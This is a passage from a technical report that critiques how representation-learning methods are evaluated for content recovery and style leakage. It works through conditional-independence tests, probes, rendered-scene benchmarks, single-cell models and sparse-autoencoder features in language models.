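With α = 0.05, β = 1 and two zeros in V, the limit is 0.10. Model A's average of 0.12 means six errors in 50 data sets, about one more than expected. Whether a score is low depends on the size of V. With ten latent variables and ten codes, each meant to capture one variable, V has 90 zeros, so a perfect representation could average 4.5.

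Yao and colleagues state the bound for tests that use separate samples, and recommend correcting for multiple testing if the tests share one sample. The bound also holds for a shared sample, as long as each test keeps its error rate, because the expected number of errors is the sum of the tests' individual error probabilities. Sharing a sample does make errors more likely to occur together. The correction reduces false alarms but makes small leaks harder to detect.

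T-MEX counts mismatches and does not measure the size of a fault. Model B scored lower than model C (1.18 against 2.00), although model B had lost a third of the content's variance. Model B's mean and standard deviation imply one mismatch in each of 41 data sets and two in each of the other nine. With enough data, a precise test will also reject a code whose leakage is too small to matter.

A T-MEX of 0 also does not mean that the code contains all of the content, so a content probe is still necessary. For example, the one-number code c₁ + c₂ depends on both content variables and on no style variable, so it matches V perfectly, but it gives the same value to many different shapes.

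Testing each style variable separately, with content and the other style variables held fixed, can also miss leakage. If the code contains s₁ and s₂ is an invertible function of s₁, neither variable adds information about the code once the other is known, so both tests pass despite the leakage. Very similar style variables cause a milder version of this problem. Testing the code against the whole style block jointly, with only content held fixed, avoids it.

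### Choosing the conditional-independence test

With continuous variables, few observations have exactly the same content, so a test has to estimate what the code would be at each content value. Yao and colleagues cite a theorem by Shah and Peters that no test can both control false alarms in every case and detect every kind of dependence. The result of T-MEX therefore depends on which test it uses.

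The generalised covariance measure predicts both the code and the style variable from the conditioning variables and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It can miss leakage that has no linear trend. In the running example, let the code be c + 0.1(e² − 1), with e normally distributed. The prediction errors given content are then 0.1(e² − 1) and e, which are dependent but uncorrelated.

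Yao and colleagues instead used the projected covariance measure, which tests whether adding one variable to the conditioning variables improves the prediction of another. The result can depend on which variable is predicted. The style determines this code exactly, so a test that predicts the code would find the leak. Predicting the style from the code would fail, because e² gives no information about the sign of e. For an encoder and renderer without noise, predicting the code is the better choice, because if the code depends on style at all, its average must change with style for some content.

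The regressions inside the test also need to be flexible enough to fit nonlinear relationships. Yao and colleagues used linear regressions in their simulation, which suited the linear relationships between their variables. But block-identifiability allows the code to be a nonlinear function of content, and linear regressions can then make style appear to leak into the code when it doesn't. Suppose the code is c³ and style is s = c³ + e, where c and e are independent standard normal variables. The code depends only on content, but linear regressions on c leave c³ − 3c in the remainders of both code and style, and these remainders have a correlation of 0.93. A sufficiently flexible regression would predict the code exactly from c, leaving no remainder to correlate with style.

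The same kind of test also works with labelled recordings, where no renderer is available. Yao and colleagues applied it to 44 videos, each showing three ants, from a randomised experiment on whether pathogen exposure changes grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers on features from a pretrained vision model to label frames as grooming or not. A classifier's label should depend on the true behaviour, and on the treatment only through that behaviour.

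High accuracy doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect. Suppose ants groom in 20 per cent of frames whether treated or not, and a classifier correctly labels all the grooming but also mislabels 5 per cent of the other frames for untreated ants and 10 per cent for treated ones. With equal numbers of frames from each group, it is 94 per cent accurate, but the estimated effect is four percentage points when the true effect is zero. Among classifiers with more than 80 per cent accuracy, those that passed the test gave less biased estimates on average than those that failed. The reported p-value was 0.0047, but this overstates the evidence because the classifiers shared videos and features and so were not independent.

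### A check on a real optical system

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* reports style scores from a physical apparatus. A light source with adjustable red, green and blue levels shines through two rotating polarisers towards a camera. The experimenters set the three colour levels and two polariser angles, so they knew all five latent variables, and they chose correlated values.

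One test of the method from *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* used 60,000 observations. The camera images depend on all five variables, which are three colours and two polariser angles. A set of light and current sensors depends only on the colours, and each of the two angle sensors depends on the angle of one polariser. Comparing the images with the light and current sensors should therefore isolate the three colours, and comparing them with an angle sensor should isolate that angle.

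Because the variables were correlated, the researchers did not expect style scores near zero, and they counted a content block as recovered if its content scores were high. Elsewhere the paper also requires significantly lower style scores. Neither rule is reliable when content and style are dependent, since a code that also contains style information can have a high content score, and a code that contains only the content can have a high style score. Regressing the angles on the true colour levels would have given the style score to expect from a code that contains only colour.

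By their rule, the method recovered the colours consistently, even though different colour settings could produce similar sensor readings, which violates the theory's invertibility condition. It failed on the polariser angles, although that task looks easier because the sensor readings are almost exact copies of the angles. The encoders for the angle sensors learned to pass the angle through, but the image encoder did not capture it. A network of the same design could recover the angles from images when trained with labels, so the images contained the information.

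The reported score averages over the two encoders in each comparison, so one perfect encoder and one useless one would give 0.5. Separate scores for each encoder would have shown where the fault was. Results were about the same when a noise-free simulator replaced the apparatus, so measurement noise was probably not the main cause.

The paper's test of another method, CITRIS, avoided the problem of dependence. CITRIS learns from time series in which the experimenter records which variable was changed at each step, and it assigns a group of code coordinates to each latent variable. The training data had strong dependences, but for the evaluation the researchers collected 1,000 further observations with all five variables drawn independently and uniformly.

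Each group should then predict only its own variable. On the real data, the average R² for a group's own variable was 0.09, and the highest R² for a wrong variable was 0.62. The evaluation variables were independent, so correlation between them cannot explain the 0.62. At least one group contained information about a variable it should have excluded.

### Comparing the remedies

The table below applies several remedies to the perfect code c and the two leaky codes from the running example, where s = 2c + e. All scores assume ideal probes and unlimited data.

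| Measurement | c | 0.8c + 0.1s | 1.2c − 0.1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content score | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Style score (baseline 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Style score when c and s are drawn independently | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Movement of the code when style is redrawn | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Style score from c and ĉ together | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

The easiest remedy is to compare the style score with a baseline, because this needs only the latent variables that the probe already uses. The comparison detects the code that adds style but misses the one that subtracts it. The baseline should come from a flexible regression on the same samples. If style were c² + e, for instance, a linear baseline would be 0, and a perfect code would seem to leak style. A linear probe can also cause the opposite error, where leakage is missed. In the running example, the clean code c³ has a linear style score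 of only 0.48, so a code could leak a good deal of style and still score below the baseline of 0.80.

If the latent variables are independent in the evaluation data, the expected style score is 0, so no baseline is needed. Both leaky codes then score above 0, but the difference may be too small to detect in a small sample. Using such data requires control over the system that generates them. It also tests the encoder on combinations that were rare in training, such as short red objects if red objects were usually tall. A poor result may therefore mean that the encoder handles unfamiliar objects badly rather than that it encodes style in familiar ones.

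A renderer also allows a more direct test. One fixes the content of an object, draws two styles s and s′ from the styles that occur with that content, and measures how far the code moves:

E‖ĉ(c, s) − ĉ(c, s′)‖² / (2 Var(ĉ)),

where Var(ĉ) is the total variance of the code. The result is the share of the code's variance that remains when content is fixed. It is the same for both leaky codes because the sign of the leak has no effect. No probe is involved, so a badly tuned regression cannot distort it. The numerator is the alignment loss of von Kügelgen and colleagues, measured on new styles in place of training augmentations.

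The measure depends on which new styles the test uses. If the training filter shifts hue only slightly, a code that records "reddish or bluish" may hardly move under that filter, but it will move when the test draws from the full range of hues. A code that stores style in its later decimals also barely moves, so the measure can be close to 0 for it too. Decorrelating and rescaling the code first prevents its largest coordinates from masking movement in the others.

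Conditional-independence tests need no renderer and are much more sensitive to small leaks. One way to turn them into a score, shown in the last row of the table, is to predict style from the true content alone and then from the content and the code together. For both leaky codes the score rises from 0.80 to 1, because content and code together determine e. It helps to regress the code on content first, rescale the residual to unit variance and give it to the style probe, which might otherwise treat it as noise. Like the projected covariance measure, this version can miss a leak of e², so one should also test whether style improves prediction of the code.

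Like the reverse regression, all tests that condition on recorded content need a complete list of the content variables. If the list omits a content variable correlated with hue, such as lamp brightness, the baseline will be too low and a correct code will appear to leak hue. Redrawing styles in the renderer avoids this error as long as everything except style stays fixed, including unrecorded content.

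If content determines style in the available data, no regression or conditional test can detect leakage, because no two observations have the same content but different styles. The experimenter then has to create the missing combinations, and the result will show how the encoder treats objects it never saw in training.

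## Applying the test to images and other complex data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes with known latent variables, to run the test on images as well as simulated numbers. They used it to find out which of these variables stay in the content code under common image augmentations.

### The Causal3DIdent scenes

Each picture shows one of seven objects (a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head) above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. The object's class and ten continuous variables determine the scene: three variables for the object's position, three for its rotation, three for the hues of the object, spotlight and background, and one for the spotlight's position.

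The renderer samples the class, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background hue independently. The object's other properties follow a causal graph. Its rotation depends on its class, and its position along two of the three axes depends on its class and the spotlight's position. Its hue depends on its class. For hares and dragons, it also depends on the hues around the object, so that hares blend in.

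Because of these dependences, even a code that contains only the class gets some scores above 0. If the seven classes are equally common, the published distributions imply that such a code would score about 0.31 on object hue and 0.28 on rotation. It would score 0.46 on one position axis and 0 on the other two, for an average of 0.15.

The encoder was a ResNet18, a standard image network, followed by a layer of 100 units and an output of eight numbers. The researchers trained it with InfoNCE on pairs of views made in two ways. The first was to augment the image by distorting its colours, rotating it in quarter turns, or cropping and resizing it. Large crops kept at least 80 per cent of the image's area, while small crops could keep as little as 8 per cent. The second was to change chosen latent variables directly and look up the existing image that best matched the new values.

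The table gives the average over three runs. The class score comes from a linear classifier, and the other scores are R² from kernel ridge regression. The last row gives the calculated score for a code that contains only the class.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
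| Latents: hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Image: large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Image: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Latents: positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Image: large crops and colour | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Image: small crops and colour | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
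| Latents: positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Image: rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Latents: rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Image: rotation and colour | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Latents: rotations and hues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Class only (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

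### Shortcuts in the augmented images

As expected, colour distortion removed hue from the code but kept much of the information about the object's position. However, it also lowered the class score to 0.42, even though changing an object's colour does not change its class. When the researchers changed the hue variables directly, the class score was 1.00.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. The renderer gives each part of the scene one hue, but colour distortion produces colour combinations that the renderer never would. Anything that stays constant within this extra variation also counts as content, and the encoder can use it to match two views without learning the object's shape.

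With small crops, the encoder learned a simpler shortcut, background hue, which scored 1.00. Every other continuous variable scored 0, and the class score was 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes. A small crop can miss the object but usually includes some background, and background hue differs from picture to picture, so the encoder can pair most views by background hue alone. Large crops usually show the object too. With them, object hue scored 0.87, but the class score was still only 0.28.

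Cropping and colour distortion each remove a shortcut that the other leaves available. Colour distortion prevents the model from matching views by background hue, and cropping prevents it from matching them by position in the frame. With both, the class score rose to 0.97 for large crops and 1.00 for small ones. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs also works best with this combination.

With small crops and colour distortion, the code contained much more than class. Spotlight position scored 0.93, although the renderer draws it independently of class. Object position scored 0.69 and rotation 0.56, both far above the class-only values. These scores contradict von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that the combination isolates class as the only content variable. The result is not surprising for a code with eight coordinates, since a code containing only class would take just seven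 distinct values, and the entropy term rewards spreading the codes out further.

Rotating the image turns the object and also moves it around the frame, so it changes more than the three rotation variables. The code again relied on hue, and the class score was 0.33. Adding colour distortion raised the score to 0.59.

Adding an augmentation can also restore a variable to the code. Small crops and colour distortion together nearly eliminated background hue from the code, but adding image rotation as a third augmentation brought it back, because two of the three augmentations favoured retaining it.

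### Missing content under direct changes

Direct changes to the latent variables always preserved class and removed the intended style. When only positions changed, for example, object position scored 0.16, almost exactly the class-only value. However, the codes also lacked some of the content they should have encoded. When only hues changed, rotation was content and should have scored 1, but it scored 0.30, barely more than class alone would give. Spotlight hue scored 0.00 even when it was content because only positions or only rotations changed.

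One possible reason is that the views did not share content exactly. The researchers chose the second view from existing pictures. With tens of thousands of pictures per class spread over ten dimensions, the closest match typically differs by about 0.2 in each variable, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the matching kept the class fixed, class was the only variable that both views shared exactly. Another possible reason, suggested by von Kügelgen and colleagues, is that with a limited number of comparison pictures, some content isn't needed to tell views apart.

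Some variables may also be hard to see in the images. The researchers checked for this by training a network with labels, but only on the robot-arm photographs. Probes on the contrastive codes never scored above 0.03 for object shape there, and even the network trained with labels scored only 0.25 on the original photographs. Such a network is a useful check but doesn't set an upper limit, because on small crops it scored 0.85 for background colour while a probe on the contrastive code scored 1.00.

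The researchers repeated the main experiment with Barlow Twins and found mostly the same pattern. They describe the findings as robust to the weight on decorrelating the code, but the results for small crops with colour distortion changed considerably. Increasing the default weight tenfold raised the score for class from 0.81 to 0.99 and lowered the score for background hue from 0.85 to 0.16.

### Comparing probes and layers

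The researchers also ran both kinds of probe on the layer of 100 units just before the output. The table shows four cases.

| Variable and training | Role | Output, kernel ridge | Output, linear | Earlier layer, kernel ridge | Earlier layer, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background hue, large crops | content | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Vertical position, hues changed | content | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
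| Position along the x axis, positions changed | style | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Background hue, hues changed | style | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the output encodes background hue almost perfectly, but in a strongly nonlinear form. Someone who ran only the linear probe would conclude that the encoder discards most of the hue. The gap between the R-squared values of 1.00 and 0.20 rules out an affine relationship but not block-identifiability.

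A linear probe on the earlier layer can combine many different functions of hue across 100 coordinates, and some weighted sum of them can come close to hue itself. The linear score of 0.98 therefore does not mean that this layer represents hue more faithfully.

The second row shows a different kind of failure. Vertical position is content when only hues change, yet even kernel ridge regression scores just 0.15 at the output. The score of 0.88 at the earlier layer shows that the image contains the object's vertical position and that most of the network preserves it, but the final step loses it. The content theorems apply to the output, so the high score at the earlier layer cannot support a claim about the output.

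The output is computed from the earlier layer, so an ideal probe can never score lower on the earlier layer than on the output, and only the size of the increase is informative. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the earlier layer is useful because it preserves content, and that its style scores are not significantly higher. The third row contradicts the claim about style. When positions changed, the x position was style, and its score rose from 0.01 at the output to 0.78 at the earlier layer. The earlier layer therefore preserves more of both content and style, so better content scores alone don't justify switching to it when a style-free representation is needed.

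Using the earlier layer did not remove the shortcuts either. The class score rose from 0.42 to 0.71 under colour distortion alone, but only from 0.14 to 0.20 under small crops alone.

### Later tests on simulated scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark with more varied scenes. It contains about 200,000 simulated images and 140,000 simulated videos in 24 scenes, including falling objects, robots and road traffic. The true latent variables come from the simulator. The causal graphs follow physical laws or traffic conventions, except in the images of people, where the researchers invented the relationships.

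They tested several methods on three physical scenes and reported both MCC and R². The table gives averages over the three scenes.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Sufficient change (uses differences between domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Multi-view alignment, after von Kügelgen and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

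Contrastive learning and multi-view alignment are designed to recover content only as a block, so their low MCC is not a failure. Their R² shows that the codes contain most of the information about the latent variables. Chen and colleagues state that an R² of 1 indicates perfect block-wise identifiability, but that also requires the code to exclude style, which none of their metrics tests. The scenes come with several camera views, so predicting the camera from the code would have been an easy test for style leakage.

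The scores also depend on whether the regression is linear or nonlinear. The definition of R² allows either, and the researchers do not specify which one they used when reporting the results. Some latent variables are exact functions of others. In the scene with a refracted light ray, the three variables are the angle of the incoming ray, the refractive index of the liquid and the angle of the refracted ray. Snell's law determines the third from the other two. A code that keeps only the first two therefore loses no information, but a linear probe may still give it a lower score, as with the voltage in the circuit example.

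Chen and colleagues also trained the sufficient-change method with incorrect domain labels and obtained an R² of −6.77. This number means the regression failed on the test data, but it does not measure how much information the representation lost.

In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (October 2026), Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick used two of the CausalVerse scenes and a simulated two-legged robot. They froze a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, converted each video frame into the model's internal features, and trained a small network to turn those features into a code. The simulators supplied the true state, which had 6 variables for a falling object, 25 for a robot arm and 6 for the two-legged robot.

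With the two best training objectives, a nonlinear regression from code to state had an R² between 0.998 and 1.000 in all three settings, while MCC was between 0.63 and 0.70. The codes therefore determined the state almost completely, but their coordinates did not correspond one-to-one to the state variables. An older method, iVAE, had nearly identical scores.

These scores are hard to interpret without further baselines. The comparison omits the diffusion features before the small network processed them, and a nonlinear probe might already have scored close to 1 on those. The states also include velocities, which a still frame does not normally reveal. Velocity may follow from position in these simulations, for example if every object falls from rest at the same height. The diffusion model's conditioning inputs might also supply the information. Regressing the state on time and the other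 auxiliary variables alone would help distinguish these explanations.

Sandilya and colleagues predicted the state from the code but not the code from the state, and did not test whether the code also contained irrelevant details of the scene. They did test whether a model built on the learned code could predict the effect of a command. In the simulator, commanding the walking robot to move forward raised its forward velocity by 0.027 after one step and 0.046 after a second. The model predicted increases of 0.003 and 0.028, even though the R² for predicting the state from the code rounded to 1.000. After one step, the model's error was almost four times that of a model trained on the true state, so the learned code or its conversion back to a physical state must account for much of the error.

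The two studies also show that scores are hard to compare across papers. On the robot-arm scene, iVAE had an R² of 0.62 in the first study and 1.000 in the second. The studies used different inputs and possibly different state variables and probes, so these scores can't be used to determine which implementation recovered more.

### Single-cell data without known latent variables

In biology, the true latent variables are usually unknown. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied how switching genes on or off changes the activity of other genes in a cell (*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, 2026). Their model, PerturbedVAE, has one block for background activity that these perturbations leave unchanged and another for activity that responds to them. In this report's terms, the first block is content and the second is style.

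They could measure R² for the blocks only on simulated data. Adding a loss that aligns the background codes of perturbed and unperturbed cells raised the background block's R² from 0.66 to 0.97, the responsive block's R² from 0.93 to 0.95, and the responsive block's MCC from 0.81 to 0.86. Each R² measures how well a block predicts its own variables. The researchers did not report how well the background block predicts the responsive variables, so the scores do not test for leakage. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the background block up to a linear map, so a linear probe is the appropriate test of that claim.

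For real cells, the paper reports an R² of 0.99 for single-gene perturbations and 0.98 for pairs of genes, but this R² instead compares predicted and measured gene activity, averaged over cells. Genes differ greatly in their normal activity, and most perturbations change only a few of them, so a model can score well while missing much of the perturbation's effect. In a separate comparison on pairs of genes, a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.984 and PerturbedVAE scored 0.987.

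Jiang and colleagues checked the background block on real data by plotting it and looking for stability across perturbations. A block that gave every cell the same code would pass that check. The alignment loss also favours such a code, because it pairs each perturbed cell with a sampled unperturbed one. If the two cells differ in their background activity, their codes can match exactly only if they leave out that difference. The model's reconstruction loss discourages this collapse, but without the true latent variables, R² cannot be used to determine which effect is stronger.

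A partial leakage test is still possible, because the experimenters know which gene they perturbed in each cell. If a flexible classifier can predict the perturbation from the background block, the block contains style. Jiang and colleagues used a linear classifier to show that perturbations are harder to read out from general-purpose models of cells than from a simple principal component analysis. On the background block, a flexible classifier should score no better than chance, and there should also be evidence that the block still distinguishes between cells.

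### Chosen labels in language models

For language models, researchers can choose the true variables by writing sentences to a specification. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated more than 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two labels correlated, such as positive sentiment and science. The labels describe the sentences correctly, but a language model trained on other text may not organise its internal representation around them.

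The researchers studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing their parameters. They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given sentence. Linear probes isolated the labels better than sparse autoencoders until the correlation between labels reached about 0.9.

This study did test whether features contained information about other concepts. Most features of the sparse autoencoders predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers recovered every concept from the full set of features. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

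Mueller and colleagues then changed the feature most correlated with each label and measured the effect on all the labels. They defined selectivity as the size of the effect on the intended label divided by the summed effects on labels of other concepts. For one type of autoencoder on Pythia, average selectivity was 0.29, so the unintended effects added up to more than three times the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other labels, so each averaged roughly 40 per cent of the intended effect. The best average for any autoencoder was 0.84.

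However, the features hardly interacted. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. This R² measures whether effects add up, which they can do even when the features are poorly selective. Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Changing both raises sentiment and tense by 3 each, as addition predicts, even though each feature affects both concepts.

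Editing a feature that predicts one concept can still change several concepts. This may be partly because the experiment changed only one of the features that carry each concept. Features that detect a concept in the input may also differ from those that control it in the output, so the researchers repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the output. The experiment covered only four categorical concepts in artificial sentences, so it does not establish how often such side effects occur in ordinary text.
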